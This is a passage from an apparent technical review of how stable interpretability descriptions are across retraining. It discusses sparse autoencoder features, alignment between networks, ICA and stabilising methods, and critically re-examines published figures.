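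A combined test would use the description of a feature in one run to predict the activations of its match in another. To pass, the feature would need a match that points in a similar direction and responds to the same inputs. The recurring "blue square" feature would still pass, even in a network that represents colour and shape separately. Masking the feature would not reveal the separate representation, because masking removes both the blue and the square, and predictions would get worse just as they would if the network had a single unit for the combination.

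## Retraining the AI model itself

When researchers retrain the network as well as the SAE, a change in either one can cause the descriptions to disagree. Suppose an SAE on one network has a feature for legal citations, and an SAE on a retrained copy has none. The second network may represent legal citations differently, or its SAE may have missed them.

Separately trained networks have no common coordinate system, so researchers usually fit a translation between them before comparing them. A flexible enough translation can create misleading agreement between networks that have little in common.

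### Several networks and several fits

To separate the two sources of disagreement, a researcher can train several networks and fit the tool several times on each. Here are made-up scores for some property of an SAE:

| | SAE 1 | SAE 2 | SAE 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Network C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A researcher who trained only SAE 1 on each network would find a standard deviation of 0.1 and might put all of it down to the networks. The rows show that SAEs on a single network vary just as much. The variance within rows, 0.01, measures the tool. The variance of the row averages is also 0.01, but it still contains some tool variation, because each average covers only three SAEs. With S fits per network, the correction is

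network variance = variance of the averages − tool variance / S

which gives 0.01 − 0.01/3, or about 0.0067. The networks therefore differ with a standard deviation of about 0.08, slightly less than the tool's 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to whole dictionaries. SAEs trained on two identical networks would, on average, score no higher than two SAEs trained on one network, so the agreement between two SAEs on one network is the realistic ceiling. That ceiling can be far below 1, the score of an SAE compared with itself. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average similarity of only 0.376 between two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. A similarity of 0.35 between two different language models would therefore be good, because it is close to that ceiling.

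### The nested study of physics networks

*PhysSAE* comes close to the full design. It trains three networks for each of six equations, including heat flow and a travelling wave. Each network has five hidden layers of 128 units, takes a position x and a time t, and outputs the solution at that point. *PhysSAE* then trains three SAEs, each with 512 features, on the last hidden layer of every network, for a total of 54 SAEs.

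SAEs trained on the same network had few features in common. Their matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5%, about eight of the 512, reached 0.7. The best match among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.27, so most pairs were only slightly better than chance. Paulo and Belrose found 30% overlap on Llama under a stricter rule. Weak sparsity may explain part of the difference. On average, 77 to 141 features were active at once, or 15% to 28% of the dictionary, compared with 0.4% in the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues.

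Causal localisation seemed much more stable. The test picks the feature whose activation correlates best with a known physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient. It subtracts that feature's contribution from the hidden layer and records where the network's output changes. The footprint is the smallest share of the domain that contains 80% of the total change. It averaged 0.32 for SAE features and 0.59 for components from two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The footprint's standard deviation across networks was reportedly below 0.05 for four of the six equations. *PhysSAE* concludes that localisation is a property of the network's representation and not of any particular SAE.

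That conclusion needs more support. The causal test used only the first of the three SAEs on each network, so the spread across networks combines variation between networks with variation between SAEs. Because the two variances add, a small total would still mean that both are small. But a standard deviation estimated from three values is very imprecise. If the values are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends to about six times the estimate. The figure also can't be confirmed from the published table, because the standard deviations there, 0.11 to 0.33, include differences between physical quantities.

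A more basic problem is that the footprint does not depend on the feature's direction. The change in output at each point is

Δu(x, t) = z(x, t) · (Wd)

where z is the feature's activation, d is its direction and W holds the output layer's weights. The product Wd is the same everywhere in the domain, so it sets the size of the change but not its shape. The footprint depends only on where the feature is active. Two SAEs with unrelated directions, even frozen random ones, would have equal footprints if their chosen features were active over equally small regions. PCA components usually have larger footprints because they are rarely near zero, while sparse codes are near zero over much of the domain. A sparse dictionary with a plain linear encoder did almost as well as the SAE, at 0.34, and beat it on three of the six equations.

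So a stable footprint is compatible with an unstable dictionary, but it provides little evidence about whether the networks share a mechanism. Removing random features of similar activity could have provided a useful control, but *PhysSAE* defines success as a negative difference from that control and then counts a positive difference as success when it reports the results.

The correlations with physical quantities are better evidence that something recurs across networks. For each equation, the highest correlation for any feature, averaged across the three networks, was between 0.68 and 0.94, with a standard deviation of at most 0.052. But some of this agreement may be trivial. The 0.94 was for the quantity x − 30t, in networks that failed to solve their equation. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with t, which is one of the network's two inputs.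 The feature may therefore just track t, whereas *PhysSAE* interprets the correlation as a sign that the networks had learned the path along which the wave travels.

### From physics networks to language models

The study's design applies to language models better than its numerical results do. A physics network takes two numbers as input, so its activations can vary along only two dimensions, however many units it has. Researchers can also calculate what a feature should track, because the network's equation has a reference solution. Language models have no such reference. The simple formula for the footprint holds because only a linear output layer follows the hidden layer. An intervention in the middle of a language model passes through many more layers, so the feature's direction affects which outputs change as well as how much they change.

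*How Pruning Reshapes Features* applies part of the design to language models. It deletes a share of each network's weights, then trains SAEs with different seeds on the result. A pruned network usually stays close to its original coordinates, so the comparison needs no translation. When two SAEs were trained on the same network with different seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features were each other's nearest neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.7. Yet pruning affected this share in much the same way whichever seeds the researchers compared. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 2.7% to 2.1% after they removed the 60% of weights closest to zero. Under most conditions, the standard deviation between pairs of seeds was below 0.2 percentage points.

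This regularity is real but not surprising, because the share of features that match can be steady even when chance decides which ones do. If each of 9,000 features had an independent 2.5% chance of matching, the share would vary by only about 0.16 percentage points from run to run. A steady share can therefore support a claim about pruning, but not one about a particular feature.

### How differently retrained models behave

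It helps to know how much two language models differ in behaviour before comparing their internals. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, estimated this difference from the probabilities that models gave to the same 10,000 texts. They fitted no mapping between the models, because a text's probability means the same thing in every model.

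Versions of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds had an average KL divergence of 0.11 bits per byte of text. Over a 100-byte passage, that adds up to 11 bits, so a typical passage generated by one version is about 2,000 times as probable under that version as under another. The difference is still small by the standards of language models. Increasing the model's size from 410 million parameters to 1 billion produced a divergence of 0.28 bits per byte, and increasing it to 6.9 billion produced 1.7. Fine-tuned models typically differed from their originals by 0.2 to 0.4 bits per byte. Training one model for another 1,000 steps changed it by only 0.02 to 0.07, so a new seed changes the model more than a little extra training does.

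van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released many of these retrained models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Their seeds change both the starting weights and the way documents are grouped into training batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but individual answers were less so. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical answers, and found values of about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they gave the same answer to 62.5%.

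A retrained model can keep its benchmark accuracy while getting different questions right, so an ability vector that depends on particular answers may describe one training run and not the training recipe. These models are small, however, and retrained versions of a larger model that answers most questions correctly could differ on fewer questions.

Some training runs also go wrong. Two of the ten 410M models had unusual accuracy and spikes in training loss. A random sample of three of the ten would include at least one of these two 53% of the time. Researchers running a nested study with only three networks should therefore check that each one trained normally before treating their differences as ordinary variation.

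To study the models' internal representations, van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and got similar results across seeds. They fitted a new probe to each network, which allows more freedom than a shared translation would. The results therefore show that a probe can extract similar information from each network, but not that the networks store it in corresponding directions.

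### What a translation can create

A flexible translation can appear to match two networks even when their activations are unrelated. Suppose each network's activations have d coordinates, and a researcher fits a linear map from one network to the other on N inputs. On average, the map will explain a share d/N of the variance on those same inputs. With 768 coordinates, that is 77% for 1,000 inputs and less than 1% for 100,000. Measuring the fit on new inputs removes this false match.

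*Double Trouble* (2026) studies the effects of training a language model on two languages. It fits a rotation between two models on one set of English words, then measures how much the models disagree about other concepts. It compares the disagreement for bilingual models with the average disagreement between models trained only on English, so that ordinary variation between runs does not count as an effect of the second language.

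Nelson and colleagues compared four kinds of translation on pairs of pretrained networks. The reordering could also flip signs, and the rotation could also change the overall scale. For ICA, they transformed each network's representation separately, then reordered the resulting coordinates to match. The table gives the average remaining error as a share of the greatest distance between any two inputs in the representation.

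| Pair of networks | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

(A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.)

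Rotation substantially improved the match for every pair, so the choice of axes accounts for much of the mismatch between individual coordinates. ICA recovered only part of that gain, from 25% for Pythia to 59% for the first masked autoencoders. ICA is a stricter test than rotation because it finds each network's axes from that network's data alone.

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the Pythia models as excellent, as theory predicts for a language model's final representation. But a linear map lowered Pythia's error by only 13% compared with a rotation, and left it about three times as large as the masked autoencoders' error. For the autoencoders, the theory predicts agreement up to a rotation, yet a linear map cut the error by more than half. All the errors were also measured on the inputs used to fit the translations, which favours the linear map most. The error scale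 depends on the two most distant inputs, so a single outlier can make every error look small. The results don't refute the theorems, which assume ideal training, but they support them only roughly.

A translation between models can have lower reconstruction error and still be worse at matching their representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that learned different languages separately. Without a translation, choosing the nearest representation in the other model found the right counterpart in the other language 0.2% of the time. Fitting a single rotation raised this to 88.7%. Two more flexible translations, a linear map with a shift and a small neural network, had lower reconstruction error than the rotation but were worse at finding the counterpart. They can reduce error by shrinking some directions, which may also remove differences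 needed to tell sentences apart.

Rotations can also align models with different architectures, at least near the output. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) maps five language models from four organisations into one shared space using only rotations. At the final layer, retrieval between models was 91% to 93% accurate. The shared space did not hold in the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs, or extend to mathematical notation.

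Researchers can steer a language model by adding a direction to its activations, so a more practical test is whether a direction translated from one model can steer another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that translating directions with a rotation kept 81% to 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. In some cases, though, both translations achieved only part of the effect of a direction taken from the receiving model itself.

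### Single neurons and single features

Two models can align well overall without their individual neurons or features having counterparts. Early tests compared neurons directly. *Towards Universality* (2024) lists several studies, including one by Gurnee and colleagues (2024), that correlated neurons between identically designed models with different seeds. Pairing neurons does not mix coordinates, so it has much less freedom than a rotation to create agreement.

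In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that units in different language models match slightly better than they do after a random rotation. They compared Pythia-160M with other language models on 627 sentences. They paired each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27. When they scrambled the units of one model with a random rotation and repeated the matching, the average fell only to 0.25.

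More than nine tenths of the apparent agreement between units therefore did not depend on those particular units. The small drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so the original axes recur slightly more than arbitrary ones would. Two versions of Pythia-160M with different seeds agreed better, at 0.30, but scrambling the units lowered their agreement by a similar amount.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared SAE features across nine versions of Pythia-70M with different seeds. The features seemed to match almost perfectly without any translation. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. But the paper also reports that the networks' coordinate systems differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. If so, the features should match only at the chance level, a cosine of about 0.18 for dictionaries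 of this size.

The contradiction could be explained by a shared SAE seed, which is also the suspected cause of the matches between layers of Gemma 2. The SAEs were trained on only about 65,000 tokens of activations, so their directions may have stayed close to their starting values. If matching directions in two SAEs each kept a cosine of 0.96 with the same starting direction, they would have a cosine of about 0.92 with each other. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each SAE would test this.

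McCann also applied one network's SAE to the other networks, so differences between SAEs could not affect the comparison. Without a rotation to align the networks' activations, the SAE reconstructed the later layers worse than always predicting the average activation would. With one fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. A control on a much smaller network weakens this evidence for shared features. There, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions in which activations vary most.

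The activations of individual features are more informative. On the same text, a feature's activations in two networks had an average correlation of at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Both networks used the same SAE, so a different SAE seed cannot explain why the correlations stayed well below 1. Either the networks represent some things differently, or a rotation is too simple to translate between them.

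## Methods that make descriptions more stable

To make a description more stable, a method has to reduce the number of solutions that training can reach, which is easy if nothing else matters. If researchers all used the same fixed list of random directions as their dictionary, any two runs would match perfectly, whatever their seeds. But the dictionary would also be the same for GPT-2, Gemma and a network with random weights, so it would contain no information about any of them. It could still do well on some of the usual tests, as the frozen-decoder SAE of Korznikov and colleagues did on sparse probing.

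A gain in stability can mean that a method found structure that ordinary training misses, or that it picked one of several answers by convention. A convention is harmless when the answers are equivalent, as when analysts set the average ability to zero. SKILLEVAL's named skills go further by fixing what each coordinate stands for, although the scores are still learned. A convention becomes misleading when the rejected answers fit the network equally well but describe it differently, because agreement between runs then hides the choice.

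### Signed activations, less overlap and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues designed their "identifiable SAE" around their theorem on unique dictionaries and codes. It changes a TopK SAE in three ways.

- **Signed activations.** A normal SAE needs two features with opposite directions to cover a pattern that runs both ways along a line. The new version keeps the k activations that are largest in absolute value, along with their signs, so one feature is enough.
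- **A penalty on overlap.** For each input, the penalty covers the 2k features with the largest activations. It adds up each feature's squared cosines with the others, then averages these sums. Two features with a cosine of 0.8 would give 0.64. Less overlap makes it harder for two different sets of features to produce the same reconstruction.
- **A stronger encoder.** The usual encoder computes all the activations in one step. The new one takes five steps, and each step uses the previous activations to correct for features that overlap.

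The table shows the results on Pythia-160M as the changes accumulate. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between runs | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With signed activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the overlap penalty too | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
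| With the stronger encoder too | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each run has 40 active features per input, so a code overlap of 0.398 means about 23 are shared, and 0.631 means about 31. Signed activations account for the whole gain. The penalty reversed part of that gain on Pythia, though it raised code overlap on the vision model DINOv2 from 0.524 to 0.585. The full design had the best reconstruction of the four but the worst stability.

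The penalty made the dictionary determine the codes better, which was one of its intended effects, but the trained encoder did not benefit. When Nelson and colleagues computed the codes from the finished dictionaries with a standard greedy algorithm instead of the trained encoders, the penalty raised code overlap from 0.40 to 0.47.

However, low overlap between directions does not show that an SAE has learned something, because random directions also overlap very little. In 768 dimensions, the squared cosine of two random directions averages 1/768, so a set of 80 random directions would score 79/768, or about 0.10. The penalty lowered the measured value for features that are active together from 0.183 to 0.114, which is still slightly above what a fixed random dictionary would score.

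The full design did far better on artificial data, with a code overlap of 0.997 against 0.113 for TopK. But the artificial activations were negative as often as positive, which a TopK SAE can represent only with pairs of opposite features. The new design's main assumption was therefore built into the simulation. It is still unknown whether language models use opposite directions for related concepts. Where they do not, a signed feature merges two unrelated patterns, and every run could merge them in the same way.

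Signed activations showed no clear benefit in tests of how useful the features were on Pythia either. The sparse probing score was 0.906 with signed activations and 0.909 without. On a test that removes a misleading cue by setting features to zero, signed activations lowered the score from 0.381 to 0.330. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK, where zero clearly means a concept is absent.

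### Penalties on the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* makes a much simpler change, adding the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss. The decoder directions have a fixed length of one, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict matching test from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds.

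The penalty removed most of the dictionary. With 40 active features per token, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The share of features that recurred rose from under 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from fewer than 330 to about 600, perhaps doubling or somewhat more than doubling. The starting share was also unusually low. Paulo and Belrose found 42% by a similar rule on a larger Pythia model, so the penalty may have been compensating for a poor training recipe.

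The paper also tested how well individual features steer the model's writing. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the feature's described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, although the average explanation score hardly changed.

The researchers steered only with features that had received a valid description, so this comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE and none of the 300 from the ordinary SAE. A researcher who picked a live feature at random would have to count those 115 as failures. The penalised SAE's success rate would then be 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference of 1.7 percentage points between the two SAEs could easily be due to chance. The penalty seems to leave some features that steer better and others that have no valid description.

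The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size. If so, an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features should be about as stable and as easy to steer. Nobody has yet reported that comparison. Until someone does, the result is better evidence that the original dictionary was too large than that the penalty finds better features.

### Features in a fixed order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, give every feature a place in a ranking. Their SAE has to reconstruct the input from its first feature alone, from its first two, and so on:

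loss = Σ p(ℓ)‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²

Here x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction from the first ℓ entries of the dictionary, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. Early entries contribute to almost every term, so training moves the most useful features to the front. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, does the same with a few large groups of features.

Matching already removes differences in order, so a ranking can raise stability scores only if it also changes which features the SAE learns, and it can change them for the worse. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, when the true dictionary is unique, the best solution to the ordered loss is the true features in order of frequency. A small example contradicts this. Suppose that 60% of activation vectors are (1, 0), the rest are (0.8, 0.6), and only one feature may be active at a time. The two true directions together give no error, but dropping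 the second leaves 40% of the vectors with an error of 1, for an average of 0.4. If these two errors count equally, the loss is 0.2. A single feature halfway between the two vectors, ranked first and used for every input, gives an error of 0.1 in both cases, so its loss is 0.1, lower than that of the true features.

The method can still help in practice. In a simulation with 100 known features of very unequal frequency, the ordered SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true features, compared with 0.48 for ordinary ones. The average cosine between runs was 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for ordinary ones. The ordinary SAEs thus resembled one another more than they resembled the true features, so their agreement overstated their accuracy. In another simulation, based on the one by Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as TopK SAEs and reconstructed the data less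 well.

On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 features, the early features of ordered SAEs were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. The later features seem to learn very little. When Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M from the same seed but on different collections of text, the average cosine reached 0.8 and the order was almost identical. They attribute this to later features that barely move from their starting values. That part of the dictionary is therefore close to a random dictionary fixed in advance.

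### Dictionaries tied to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build dictionary entries out of observed activations. They sort a vision model's activations into 32,000 clusters and take the average of each, called a centroid. Every dictionary entry is then a weighted average of centroids plus a small correction:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + correction

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. Before the correction, each entry therefore lies in the convex hull of the centroids, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Training adjusts the weights and the corrections but not the centroids.

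On DINOv2, with 2,000 features, this raised the average cosine between runs from 0.542 for TopK to 0.927, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. No other change to a single SAE discussed here improved stability this much with so little loss of explained variance.

The geometric constraint may not be the reason for the improved stability. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations to have an average of zero. The centroids, weighted by cluster size, therefore also average to zero, which places the origin inside the hull. Unless all 32,000 centroids lie in a lower-dimensional space, the hull surrounds the origin and contains a vector in every direction, so the constraint rules out no direction. Some of these vectors may be short, but a larger activation can make up for that.

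The starting values could also explain some of the 0.927. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary entry starts as one particular centroid with a correction of zero, whatever the seed. If the runs also shared their centroids, they all began with the same dictionary. Clustering the data afresh for each run and shuffling the centroids would show how much the shared start contributed.

The codes may also be less stable than the directions. The largest cosine between two entries of the same dictionary was 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues' penalty is meant to reduce this kind of overlap, and Fel and colleagues' agreement score does not measure how the overlap affects the codes.

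Their other tests are more convincing because neither the loss nor the constraint used the answers. One test measured how closely the learned features matched the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise its classes. With 32,000 features on the vision model ConvNeXt, the best match for each class had an average cosine of 0.56, compared with 0.17 for TopK and about 0.10 for random directions. But with only 512 features, the same version scored 0.12, below TopK.

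In the other test, each image was a collage of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and the SAE needed a separate feature to detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were about 95% accurate on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. A detector that always output "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, so TopK had found little and the archetypal SAEs much more. However, the dictionaries had exactly as many entries as there were objects in the set, and nobody knows the right number for a real network.

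All of this concerns vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on language-model activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Combining several runs

Another approach accepts that runs differ and uses several of them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a method called naive bagging, which averages the reconstructions of J independently trained SAEs. The part of the error that comes from random variation between runs shrinks towards zero as J grows. With independent runs, eight SAEs cut that variance to an eighth. (The paper also covers boosting, in which each new SAE learns from what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct.)

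Averaging SAEs stabilises the reconstruction but not the features. It is equivalent to using one large SAE that contains every feature from every run, including duplicates, with each activation divided by the number of runs, J. This collection becomes more complete as it grows. A feature that appears in 5% of runs has a 66% chance of being absent from a collection of eight runs, but less than a 1% chance with 96. Two very large collections would therefore match well even if the individual SAEs were as unstable as before.

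Gerasimov and colleagues instead keep the dictionary at its normal size. They pool the features of several SAEs on GPT-2, drop any feature whose cosine similarity with one already in the pool is at least 0.7, and count how often each remaining feature recurs. They use the 16,384 most frequent features as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they train briefly on about 2 million tokens.

The pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable features, even with a modest number of source runs. An SAE built from the rarest features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time. In tests of usefulness, the pooled SAE performed about as well as the standard one. It scored higher on explanation (0.850 against 0.818) and lower on targeted probe perturbation (0.090 against 0.107). Given Chanin's estimates of measurement noise,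 the first difference is probably real and the second is too small to interpret.

In the same setting, Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to errors along directions in which the activations vary little. This could reduce instability, but it substantially lowered explained variance. They note that pooling avoids this trade-off only by drawing on several runs, so it does not show that any single training objective could do the same.

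The brief training at the end also undid some of the selection. Before it, every chosen feature had a recurrence rate well above zero, around 0.3 or more in one example. Afterwards, some features had drifted towards directions that recur less often. Those directions evidently help reconstruction, so a dictionary made only of recurring features leaves out useful information.

Pooling shows which features recur across runs, which a single run cannot show. But because pooling selects features that recur, their recurrence is not independent evidence that the pooled SAE is stable. A fairer test would be to build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare the finished SAEs. Pooling also cannot correct a bias that every run shares. If the sparsity penalty causes every run to learn a "blue square" feature, that feature will be among the first chosen.

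### Choosing axes after training

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs no change to training, but the axes it finds can also vary from run to run, because the usual algorithm starts from random values and can reach different solutions.

In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They applied independent component analysis (ICA) with 32 components to English sentences and their translations. One component often differed much more than the others between a sentence and its translation. They repeated the analysis from eight random starts for four models and ten language pairs.

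That component recurred reliably in 36 of 40 cases, covering all ten pairs in two of the models, nine in the third and seven in the fourth. In one of the failures, for Ukrainian in the model bge-m3, six of the eight starts agreed on one component, and the other two agreed only with each other. The algorithm had apparently found two distinct answers, which an average similarity would have hidden.

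Myntti and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to quantify how strongly the differences were concentrated in a few components. This summary was more stable than the result it summarized. It varied by less than about 1% between starts in 39 of the 40 cases, including some in which the component had changed.

These figures are a favourable case for ICA because they cover the most prominent of 32 components, and the restarts used the same embeddings. With many more components, the analysis found no prominent component or failed to converge.

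Other evidence suggests that the component is more than a convention. For English and Finnish in one model, the words at one end of the component were English and those at the other end were Finnish, including terms for translating into Finnish. Across 25 models, those with a more prominent component were also better at matching translations. With 64 components, the rank correlation between the two was 0.84 to 0.94 for all ten languages. For matching questions to answers, the correlation ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive depending on the language, so the link holds only for some tasks.

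### Evidence beyond agreement

Researchers can test whether a stable dictionary reflects a discovery or a convention by changing the convention. In an archetypal SAE, for example, they could replace the centroids with random points. If the dictionary stays just as stable and does just as well on the collages, the centroids contributed only a common starting point. If two sensible conventions lead to different dictionaries that do equally well on every test, the data have not determined which dictionary is right, however stable each one is.

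Another way is to replace the trained network with a random one. A dictionary fixed in advance is equally stable on both, whereas the share of stable TopK features collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2. The same control on a weight-penalised or archetypal SAE would show how much of the added stability depends on what the network has learned, because any that remained on the random network could not come from training.

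Some methods need extra care when judging stability because they train for agreement directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes one such method, Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features. Agreement within such a group shows only that training succeeded. To measure stability, a researcher would have to train a second group separately and compare the two.

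Simulations can show directly whether a method's features come from the data or from its own constraint, because the true features are known, but only if the simulated data do not share the method's assumptions. A signed SAE should also be tested on data with activations that are never negative, and an archetypal SAE on data with more features than it has dictionary entries. If a method still recovers the true features under those conditions, they did not come from its constraint.

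## What instability does and does not imply

When a description changes with the seed of the describing tool, it is tempting to conclude that it never described the AI system at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. To read a coordinate as a capability or a concept is to attribute a property to the AI system.
2. The system's properties do not depend on the seed of the describing tool.
3. The coordinate changes with that seed.
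4. Therefore, a single run does not warrant the reading.

The reading could still be true even if this conclusion is correct. One run may happen to find the right description, and other evidence, such as an experiment on the network, may support it. But many interpretability claims rest on a single run, so the argument matters if its premises hold.

### The premises

The first premise depends on how a researcher words the claim. "GPT-2 has a feature for legal citations" is about GPT-2, but "Feature 812 of this SAE is active on legal citations" is about one network and one saved SAE, so no other SAE could refute it. Researchers can easily move from the narrower claim to the broader one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half were worded in a way that allowed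 a stronger reading than the method behind them supported. Some of this may be convention, since researchers often use verbs like "encodes" loosely.

The second premise is hard to deny when the network stays frozen, but an arbitrary coordinate can still measure something real. The position of an activation vector along any direction, even a random one, is a fact about the network. The seed only affects which directions the tool picks out. Instability therefore counts against the claim that a direction is special to the network, but not against the validity of measurements along that direction.

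The third premise is true of only some coordinates. About half the features in the main GPT-2 experiment recurred in at least 95% of runs, so the argument does not apply to them. It applies fully to the raw coordinates of IRTNet, which did not correlate between runs at all.

### Objections and replies

Two runs may disagree only because their coordinates differ. If one is a rotation of the other, they agree on everything that a rotation preserves, including every prediction. A claim about a named axis would still not carry over between them, because a rotation changes the axes. Evidence is also needed that the runs differ only by a rotation. Most of the disagreement between IRTNet's runs remained even after the best rotation.

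Another possibility is that each run samples part of a larger stock of real features, just as two correct surveys of a forest can list different insects. The figures from Paulo and Belrose allow a rough check. If every real feature were equally likely to enter a dictionary of 32,768, an overlap of 42% would imply a stock of about 78,000 (32,768/0.42). But about 35% of the features in each of their nine runs had no counterpart in any other run. That is about 103,000 features that appeared only once, more than the whole estimated stock.

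The true set of features would have to be much larger and include many that training rarely finds. Strict matching inflates the count somewhat, because it treats close variants as different features. Even so, if the set keeps growing with every run, it becomes hard to distinguish from the set of all directions that slightly improve reconstruction.

The objection may still be right about particular features. A researcher could add an unmatched feature to the other run's SAE and check whether reconstruction improves on the inputs that activate that feature. If so, the other run missed something. But if each run finds only a sample of the features, no single run can show that a feature is absent.

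A researcher can also interpret something that recurs across retraining, such as a subspace or a set of predictions, instead of a single feature. This is often the right choice, but it changes the claim from "the network has a citation feature" to "the network's information about citations lies in this subspace". The new claim is less informative when the subspace is large. The unstable features on GPT-2 spread over so many dimensions that locating information in that subspace rules out little.

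Finally, a description may be useful without being unique. Someone who has tested a steering direction on 1,000 prompts knows how well it works on similar prompts, regardless of what another SAE would have found. This knowledge is about the direction's effects, not about a concept inside the network, so the argument's first premise does not apply to it. Researchers disagree about how often knowing the effects is enough.

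### Whether a description has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose think SAE features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses. In their view, researchers look for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which they can then divide further. Instability refutes the idea that the features form a complete list, but researchers can still use the categories. This position fits their evidence well, but it requires researchers to say what a decomposition is useful for and to test that use.

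Song and colleagues are less willing to accept instability, because they found that a suitable design can remove much of it. They want researchers to report consistency as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity, mainly because other projects reuse published SAEs and their feature labels. Methods for steering a model or removing its knowledge also act on particular features, so their results may depend on the seed. For a one-off study that uses an existing design, they accept that longer training may be a better use of the computing budget, as long as the researchers list the missing comparison between seeds as a limitation. They also warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still lead to plausible but unfaithful explanations.

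Nelson and colleagues, who developed the identifiable SAE, call stability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as the oversight of AI systems. They reason that if runs agree poorly with each other, they must also agree poorly with any ground truth. This holds for whole dictionaries if every run is supposed to recover the same complete set of features, but not for each feature separately. When Song and colleagues simulated dictionaries with more entries than there were true features, each run recovered those features well, but the runs agreed less with one another. Song and colleagues describe such dictionaries as different but individually valid.

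Joshi and colleagues tie the amount of uniqueness to the claim. A researcher should state the quantity of interest and then ask whether it is the same in every explanation that the evidence cannot rule out. If it is, the explanations may differ in other ways. They sort the evidence into three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Observation.** Some activations predict refusal. This shows that a classifier can detect refusal from them.
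- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that they give some control over refusal on the tested prompts.
- **Counterfactual.** For one particular prompt that got past the model's refusals, a different activation would have made the model refuse. This takes further assumptions about what else stays fixed.

None of these shows that the activations are the only refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two internal signals is on. Turning on the first signal always produces a refusal, which makes it look like the only mechanism. But on a prompt that activates both signals, the model still refuses when the first is turned off.

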